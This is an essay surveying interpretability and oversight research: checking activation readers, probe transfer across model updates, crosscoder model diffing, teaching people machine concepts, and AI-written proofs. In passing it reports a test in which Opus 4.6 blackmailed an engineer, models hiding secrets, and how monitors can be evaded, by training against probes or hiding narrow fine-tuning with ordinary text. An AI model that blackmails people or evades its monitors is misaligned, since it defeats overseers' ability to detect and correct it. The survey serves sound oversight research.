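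Šekrst and Geld accept this result but argue that the evidence came from the change in the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right. Descriptions are still useful because they can suggest what to test, and the reconstructor makes the test easy to set up.

### How to check a translation

The best checks of an activation reader use cases where the researchers already know the answer, such as a secret they planted or a hint whose effect they measured. These cases can show how often the reader is right, but they give less assurance about secrets that arise naturally, which may be harder to find. The reader also has to do better than someone who sees only the transcript. According to Denamganaï, Millicent Li and colleagues found that the transcript alone was enough to solve existing tests of activation readers, and that the readers often reported their own knowledge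 instead of the model's.

When researchers don't know what an activation represents, they can test a description of it by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. In Šekrst and Geld's preferred example, taken from earlier work, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a component that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The answer should not have changed in this way if the component was unrelated to Texas.

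This kind of test can also expose labels that only seem to explain something. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, an old model whose method for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is unusually well understood. Some directions in a sparse dictionary responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Munigety switched off fifteen of these directions at once, and the model still got 98% of the sentences right. They had some effect, but the model didn't depend on them, so it would have been misleading to label them as the source of the answer. The most selective directions tended to have the least effect.

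Interventions are more convincing when the edit doesn't contain the expected answer. Adding "mouse" to an activation might make a model say "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model must have used the information about the reward to choose its answer.

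Even a successful intervention may not show which words best describe an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. The signs became more common when they steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to become less common when they made the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing a genuine request laid out like an exam question with a natural-looking request that comes with clear evidence of a test. If the signs appeared with the exam layout rather than the evidence of a test, "suspects a test" would be a mistranslation.

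Šekrst and Geld propose that reports separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from any claim about what the activation does, and mark that claim as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They would require stricter checks where a mistake would do more harm. This is sensible, but mistakes would do the most harm in cases of hidden objectives and deliberate deception, and researchers studying a production model usually have no known answer to check against in those cases.

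They also worry that a regulator might treat the absence of an incriminating description as evidence of innocence. The results so far give little support for that inference. In one test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own words did. The researchers had sampled only fifty words or word fragments from each long response, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions taken from right beside the words in which the model voiced its suspicion did not mention it.

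## Does what we learn about one version hold for the next?

Even a description that passes every check applies to only one version of a system. If the next version represents the same information differently, a reader trained on the old version could start giving wrong answers with no outward sign. Researchers call this change in how a network represents concepts representational drift. In *Loss of Oversight*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, Taylor recommended measuring whether concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether this makes new readers harder to build. Several groups have since published relevant results.

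An update causes no drift if it rewrites only the software around the model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's updates do, because the same input still produces the same activations. A reader built for the earlier version should work as well as before, unless the new software gives the model unfamiliar kinds of input. Updates that change the weights are harder cases.

### Reusing an old probe

A probe is one of the simplest activation readers. It computes a weighted sum of the activations h,

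score = w · h + b,

and gives a warning if the score is high enough. A few hundred labelled examples are usually enough to set the weights w and the offset b.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that another company made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. On the base models, the probes gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one 88% to 93% of the time. On the successors, this figure changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points.

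The concept had moved, however, with the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotating by 17° to 35°. If only this rotation mattered, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two kinds of prompt after a rotation of θ, or 87% for 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which was more than cos θ in every case. Some of the movement was probably at right angles to w, which leaves the score unchanged. An overseer who measured only the angle might have discarded a probe that still worked.

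There are two reasons for caution. First, the probes partly detect alarming words, which are the same for every version. They beat a classifier that used only the text by 15 to 20 points on one set of prompts, but by as little as 3 on another. Second, the threshold for a warning carried over less well than the ranking. The same probes, with the same threshold, flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

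### Do concepts move during training?

Reinforcement learning seems to move concepts less than fine-tuning on examples does. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had hardly changed. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports much smaller shifts after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern for concepts related to alignment, and also finds that larger shifts tend to accompany larger changes in behaviour. This finding is compatible with Tsatsos's result, since a model can still recognise harmful requests while changing how it responds to them.

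Sparse dictionaries, which break activations into simpler features, often still work on the next version too. *SAEPO* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on a small base model and reused throughout reinforcement learning on maths and code. Of the 1,000 features most often active in the base model, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 when training ended.

Results for chat training are more mixed. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them. For Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For an early Gemma model, the base model's dictionary worked poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found that features often stay relevant after chat training but become active in different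 patterns. A feature labelled "apologies" might therefore need a new label even if the dictionary still reconstructs the activations well.

A fixed dictionary is useful for measuring change in a model because the dictionary stays the same. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on this, attributing any change in the readings to the model. But a fixed dictionary has no entry for a concept the model has just learned. The new concept will show up as an odd mixture of old features, or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

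Drift causes the most trouble when training uses the probe itself. In experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the original probe stopped measuring harmfulness reliably when training could change the activations directly through it. A newly fitted probe could still detect the concept, so the information was still present but had moved. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour continues, and tests probes that researchers update or retrain as the model changes. A system that kept whichever of its rewrites the probe flagged least might cause the same problem without any training against the probe.

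### Activation readers after an update

An update to a model can break more in a tool that describes the model's activations in sentences than in a probe that detects one thing. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four tools of the first kind, called natural language autoencoders. They applied each one, without retraining, to 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, each of which concealed a different secret word.

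Reconstruction was at least as good as before for Qwen2.5-7B and changed little for two Gemma models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.06–0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24–0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The Qwen reader became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. False descriptions can also give good reconstructions, so these scores are better for detecting when a reader has failed than for confirming that its descriptions are true.

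Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest a cheap check before reusing a reader. After scaling all activations to the same length, they calculate

shift = (average squared change in the activations) / (usual variance between prompts).

A shift of 0 means the update changed nothing, while a shift of 1 means it moved activations about as far as they normally vary between prompts. On prompts about the secret word, the median shift was 0.72 for Llama, whose reader degraded most, but it was still 0.52 for the larger Gemma model, whose reader hardly degraded. A large shift is therefore a reason to test the reader rather than discard it.

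### Finding out what is new

An old probe answers an old question, and can keep doing so while the model acquires a habit that nobody thought to look for. Crosscoders are meant to find such changes. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Researchers run both models on the same text, and the crosscoder learns to rebuild both sets of activations, h and h′, from a single list of feature strengths:

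h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

h′ ≈ a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂ + …

Each feature has a direction d in the old version and d′ in the new one. To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests that both versions share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that it is new. For example, lengths of 0.1 and 1.9 give 0.95.

Many features that look new after training were already in the old model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a small Gemma model before and after chat training. The original type of crosscoder penalises long directions, which can shrink d to zero even when the old model uses the concept. As a result, it wrongly labelled most of 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features largely avoided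 this mistake. The chat-specific features it found included one for questions about the model's own feelings and one for false statements by the user.

The comparison was still incomplete. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, which made the chat model's predictions worse. Correcting the activations with the crosscoder removed 78% of the added error near the start of a response, but only 59% over the whole response. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different circumstances.

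Small changes are especially easy to miss, because a rarely active feature contributes little to reconstruction. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained the crosscoder to rebuild the difference h′ − h, and reserved most of the dictionary for features that the versions don't share. They tested this on ten models with narrow planted changes, such as a false belief about baking. In all ten, they found a feature that affected the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The best rival crosscoder succeeded on six. Because a method designed to find differences might produce false ones, they also compared two identical models. All the values then fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out.

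### Traces of narrow training

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's is sometimes enough to show what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes averaging this difference, h′ − h, over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Researchers then convert the average into a list of related words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and see what the model writes. When they added it to a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model gave a method for baking cakes.

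An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with the results scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

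The task was easier with the test models than it would be with an ordinary update. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, even when it reads about something else. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the trace mostly disappeared and the agents no longer did well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Someone could presumably hide a narrow change the same way, by mixing in ordinary text.

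Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave such differences to their autoencoders, which had previously described only single activations. For most models with a secret word, some descriptions contained it. The word often appeared in descriptions of tokens before the user's message, so an auditor might find it without asking the model anything. But some words, especially "book", appeared in descriptions of nearly every model, so finding "book" in one description is weak evidence that it is that model's secret word.

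The autoencoders did less well on three models trained to give harmful advice. On a five-point scale, their descriptions led to an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the averaging method and 1.80 for an agent that could only ask questions. The descriptions tended to focus on the format of the text and mention its subject only briefly. Further training on differences helped Qwen more than the smaller Gemma model. For secret words not in the training set, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

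### When the successor has a new design

Fine-tuned versions of a model start from the same weights, so their activations remain roughly comparable. A successor with a new architecture may have a different number of activations, and a probe with 4,096 weights can't be applied to 5,120 activations. The overseer then has to find a new way to relate the two models.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences to convert a probe from an old model to a new one. They ran both models on the sentences, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. Across six models from four families, converted probes for properties of the input, such as whether a prompt is unsafe, generally kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained on the new model. More flexible conversions matched the 600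 sentences better but worked less well for the probes, because they distorted the directions the probes use.

Probes that predict a model's own behaviour fared worse. One type predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. It scored 0.82 when trained on the new model but only 0.62 when converted from the old one, and guessing scores 0.5. Part of the loss occurred because the two models do this on different questions. Even a perfect conversion can't fix that, because what people learned about the old model is no longer true of the new one.

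Depending on the task, a converted probe was also only about as good as one trained on between 4 and 57 labelled examples from the new model. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining whenever the original labelled examples are available. Converting a probe twice, by way of a third model, usually lost little additional accuracy, but in the worst cases the probe kept less than half of its accuracy above chance. Refitting a probe to each new version would be safer than relying on a long chain of conversions.

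Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) matched up passages that the models split into different tokens, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they hadn't known to look for. However, most of the features assigned to just one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs: a feature for following the Chinese government's line appeared in all three comparisons of Qwen with Llama, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidate features and then testing each one.

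### A routine for frequent updates

Suppose a system retrains itself every night. Before the first update, its overseers could record the activations and the readers' answers on a fixed set of test questions, and save a copy of the model. They should keep the copy because every comparison method requires the old version, which the system might otherwise overwrite. Each morning, they would run the same questions, measure how far the activations had shifted, and retest every reader on cases with known answers. If a reader still ranked cases correctly, they would only need to reset its threshold. Otherwise they would refit it, or rebuild the comparison if the architecture had changed.

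A small test can miss a real drop in accuracy. If a reader's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the expected number of mistakes on 20 cases rises only from two to four, which could easily be due to chance. On 200 cases, it rises from 20 to 40, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers have tried several parts of this routine separately. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint to track a model's drift. But neutral prompts alone could miss a narrow change, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that prompts about the fine-tuning subject shifted activations three to five times as much as neutral ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses successive checkpoints with one fixed dictionary. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic has compared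 versions of a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to trace how it learned during training to recognise tests.

So far, the log of changes is mostly a recommendation. Taylor advises developers to keep enough records to reproduce worrying behaviour, and to track the properties their safety claims depend on so that those claims "do not silently expire". For each update, a useful log would record what changed, which readers the overseers retested and which thresholds they reset.

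These experiments mostly cover a single update or one training run, so they provide little evidence about a system that changes every night for a year. Retesting also requires cases with known answers, and overseers usually don't have those for hidden goals.

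## Can people learn concepts that machines find first?

Probes, sparse dictionaries and activation readers all describe a model in words people already have. If a system sorts things in a way no human language does, even the best English label will be slightly wrong, much as "cosiness" is slightly wrong for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which can also suggest friendship. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words. They treat understanding AI as a problem of communication between two parties with different concepts. People would use some of the new words to teach machines precise human concepts, and others to refer to concepts that machines have formed.

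A useful word is neither too detailed nor too vague. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" fits everything and so gives a listener almost no information. Similarly, a full record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, and a test score is too vague. Unlike paragraph-long descriptions, words also combine easily, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

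A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the concept a new name, such as sentiment with a small M for "machine", because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

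One objection is that people can describe anything with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always exist, but think it would be too cumbersome to use. Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. This seems plausible but isn't certain, because a system could also outperform people by using familiar concepts faster and with fewer mistakes.

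People don't come to understand a concept just by naming it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. People could easily coin a word for the idea behind that move, but according to Hewitt and colleagues, they don't yet understand the idea.

### Training a word into a model

A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as an embedding, a list of numbers. To teach it a new word w, researchers add an embedding e for w and use the word in ordinary requests. They pair each request x with a response y⁺ that shows the concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't. Training then looks for the e that minimises

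average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues first tried this with response length. When they asked Google's Gemma model to ensure that an answer had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, it never complied on their test questions. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a trained word.

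They also trained a new word for diversity and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within n tries with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for ten tries. Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so it would succeed only about 20% of the time even after 100 tries. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more and it succeeded far more often.

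The researchers meant another word to convey a concept from the machine to people. They had Gemma grade its own responses, then trained the word on the difference between those with the best and worst grades. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this new sense. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gives refusals its lowest grades, so the word had captured part of how it grades responses.

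In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. When the researchers asked Gemma what the words meant, it described wrong answers as "like a digital shrug", although its training had included no definitions.

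The researchers checked such a description by putting it into a request in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Descriptions that a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average. But one word, which made Gemma overuse "like", closed the whole gap, while its description closed only 32%, so a model can follow a word that it can't define well.

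A description can also pass this check without making sense to people. When asked for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". The researchers then requested "a lack answer" to various questions, and Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A person would be unlikely to guess this sense of "lack". Google developed both models, so they may have picked it up from similar training data.

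*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a related method that trains a word from a collection of definitions instead of sample responses. The paper reports that using the word in an instruction encourages the behaviour it names, and negating the word discourages that behaviour.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People already understood nearly all the concepts in these experiments. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn new ones from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess only by playing against itself.

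AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it searches through possible continuations before choosing one. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with weaker lines it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a weaker one. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

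v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

If v meets this condition, it may represent something the chosen plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

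Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. It trained on positions that illustrated the concept and then had to find AlphaZero's moves in new ones. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

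The second filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. They extracted the main patterns from each set and tried to rebuild v from them:

novelty = error with the human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns.

The researchers kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both. The novelty test is indirect, since strong players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

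The researchers then recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports the scores as percentages, without names, and the number of puzzles solved can be calculated from them.

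| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, the natural move was to put a bishop directly on a good square. AlphaZero first placed it elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the good square. This took an extra move, but the pawn advance weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later in one variation. The grandmaster, who had chosen the natural move, called the idea "clever". He or she solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of the four afterwards.

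Other concepts were harder to learn. One was to value space and active pieces over material, and a grandmaster who had solved a puzzle on it before training missed one afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one. Schut and colleagues suggest that habits can override a concept even after someone has learned it.

The results, published in *PNAS* in 2025, are encouraging, but they come from four people and 52 puzzles in each test. If the training had no effect and the puzzles were equally hard, the chance of all four players improving by luck would be at most one in sixteen. But the later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles. The players might also have simply learned to expect strange moves. A replication would be more convincing if it added a comparison group and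 retested the players months later.

Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. The rules never change, the players could check their answers against AlphaZero's moves, and they could learn the idea from examples without a name for it. An overseer who wants to learn what an AI system means by a "brittle" design has no comparable set of answers to check against.

### Go players after AlphaGo

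Evidence from Go covers many more people but does not come from a controlled experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players made significantly better decisions, and more novel ones, after superhuman programs arrived.

To test whether players had improved just by memorising the programs' moves, the researchers excluded every human move that matched the program's best one. The remaining moves still improved sharply. This suggests that players had learned something more general, although memorised moves could also have led them into positions where good replies were easier to find. The researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the improvement.

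### Machines that teach

The grandmasters learned from fixed lines of play. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would help them find out why it had not chosen those moves.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models actively help people understand them during a conversation. A model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to match. For example, it would choose a different explanation for a user who had said they knew nothing about gravitational waves. The user, in turn, would come to understand the model better.

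A good human tutor does much the same. But a model with information about someone's beliefs can also give them explanations they are ready to accept, so a student who feels they have understood may be wrong. The grandmasters' final test is a better check because they had to solve new puzzles without AlphaZero's help. An overseer could be tested in a similar way, by predicting what a model will do in new cases after the lesson ends.

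### Correct proofs that nobody has understood

In 2026, mathematics became the largest test of whether people can learn from machines. On 23 November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, and OpenAI released one the same week. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but the proof shows that the permanent has no comparable one that uses only addition and multiplication.

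Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper was 70 pages long and came with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. No mathematician had checked the proof when it was released, but Lean had, so people could rely on the theorem if they understood its statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

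Understanding the proof helps mathematicians see what else they can do with it and where its method will stop working, which they can't learn from Lean's confirmation of the theorem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), published the next day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that the proof splits the problem into two cases, one of which relies on diagonalisation, a technique he had surveyed in 2000. The proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, although researchers in an earlier programme had expected to need it. Fortnow also explained that the method doesn't settle the more famous question of P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do things that these restricted calculations can't.

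Five days later, Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, published an explanation built around a simple property of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Suppose you divide the points into two groups, each with at least a third of them, and cut as few links as possible. Call the number of cut links β. From any connected graph and a whole number q, mathematicians can build a certain polynomial, and the number of steps L needed to compute it satisfies

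L ≥ C × q^(√β / 2),

where C depends only on the graph. If β is 100, L grows at least as fast as the fifth power of q, and if β is 10,000, at least as fast as the fiftieth. A large enough grid makes β as big as you like, so no fixed power is enough for every grid, and VP ≠ VNP follows.

The inequality is still hard to prove and needs new techniques that connect algebra to geometry. OpenAI also used these techniques to find how fast matrices can be multiplied, so mathematicians who learn them can understand more than one result. Lowengrub had thought about the problem in graduate school, which probably helped.

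Other AI-written proofs may take much longer to understand. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof of the hypothesis, also from November, comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean. At five seconds per line, reading them would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 working years. Lean spells out many steps that a mathematician would skip, so the proof probably contains far fewer new ideas than its length suggests.

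De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, an AI-written argument isn't a proof until people have understood it. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore this dispute over the word "proof", but a mathematician who wants to build on the argument has more reason to agree with them. Lowengrub's explanation shows, however, that people can sometimes understand such an argument soon after it appears.

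Programmers face a similar problem, because a program can pass all its tests even if nobody knows how to change it safely. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how people understand programs will help with proofs, because a formal proof is much like a program. Letovsky did some of that research in the 1980s, analysing what programmers said aloud as they maintained software.

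### Who will do the reading?

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas in them could do "all sorts of new things", some with practical value. At six days per paper, one person would need more than six years to read them all. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, objecting that mathematicians had not asked for the work. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics rather than a supply of unsolved problems.

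People may have little incentive to digest results that machines find first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing a favourite theorem in a remark on a lecture slide without ever writing out the proof. Others then had no reason to write it up, because they could no longer claim the discovery. AI companies may be doing the same to hundreds of theorems. Universities and journals could help by giving more credit for explaining results.

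Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, asks two or three other models to find mistakes in a promising AI-written argument, then reads it critically. The models' objections often save the reader time, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is correct, because models can make the same mistakes.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the concern that people can use AI to solve important problems without understanding them or being able to answer questions about the solutions. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video explaining its main ideas. According to *Author Video Instructions*, a human author must present the video and appear on screen, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't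 have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The committee calls its new rules experiments, and this one has weaknesses. An author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. A short live interview would be harder to fake. The videos also stay private, so they test the authors' understanding without helping anyone else learn.

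The video rule takes a lot of time. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for the previous conference. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. If every video took half a week, authors would spend about 17 working years on them in total, though STOC doesn't ask for polish. Watching each video once would take the 99 committee members about seven hours each. A public explanation can be a better use of that time. People have watched Huiberts's video for 41 hours in total, which Huiberts compares to giving the talk to an audience of 114.

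Not everyone has to learn a concept directly from the machine. Schut and colleagues chose world-class chess players because AlphaZero's ideas were most likely to be just within their reach. Those players could then teach others. For an AI system that people need to oversee, the first learners would probably be its engineers and outside evaluators. They would have to explain enough for managers and regulators to make decisions, or rely on other AI systems to explain it.

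How long a concept stays useful matters as much as how hard it is to learn. Chess and theorems don't change, so a grandmaster or mathematician can use a new idea for life. A word for what one version of Gemma considers a good response may be out of date after the next update. Learning saves time only if

hours to learn < hours saved per use × number of uses before the concept changes.

If an evaluator spends 40 hours learning a concept that saves half an hour on each check, they recover that time after 80 checks. Doing 80 checks is easy if the concept lasts a year, but hardly possible if the system changes every night. Evaluators would do better to start with concepts that have already lasted through several updates.

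## Can intermediaries connect people to much faster and more capable minds?

Someone who has learned every concept an AI system uses may still be unable to keep up with it. Suppose a digital mind thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. In eight hours, it does 8,000 hours of thinking, which would take a person almost three years of eight-hour days, working every day. If it writes one page for each hour of thought, it produces 8,000 pages in that time. A person who reads for all eight hours, at two minutes per page, can finish 240 of them, or 3%.

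A thousand systems working in parallel at human speed would write as much as the fast mind, but they would be easier to question. If you ask one of them about its plan, the plan will probably still be current when it answers. The fast mind does two working days of thinking in the minute it takes you to type the question, and may have dropped the plan by then.

### A society of many speeds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in detail what differences in speed might mean for emulated brains, which he calls ems. He assumes that an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, so ems would run at whatever speed suited their work. He expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed and managers to run faster, so that they can coordinate more tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when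 robots rule the earth*, some ems would live whole lifetimes while others began a single thought.

Ems can talk more easily if they think at similar speeds, and Hanson expects them to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the next slowest. An em could change speed by moving to different hardware, which a biological person can't do.

One of Hanson's ideas comes close to an ideal interpreter. Two ems who disagree each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a "safe". One copy shows the other its secret evidence, and only a yes or no leaves the safe. The doubter learns, without seeing the evidence, whether they would have agreed. Similarly, an emulated copy of a person's brain, running at 1,000 times human speed, could read all 8,000 pages in 16 minutes and report whether the person would approve. But nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and the copy couldn't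 follow ideas that are too difficult for the person.

### A chain of interpreters

An AI interpreter could take the copy's place, but one capable enough to follow the fast mind might itself be too fast or too complicated for people to check. The proposed remedy is a chain in which people rely on a system they understand well to explain a slightly more capable one, which explains the next. If each system is twice as fast as the one before, ten links cover a factor of 1,024. With Hanson's steps of eight, four links would more than cover that factor.

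The idea owes much to iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed combining solutions to easier problems to train AI systems on problems too hard for people to judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers questions with a model's help, and the model learns to imitate the answers they reach together. The person then repeats the process with the improved model. If the person combines ten of the model's answers each time, then after three rounds one answer from the model can do the work of 1,000 answers from the original.

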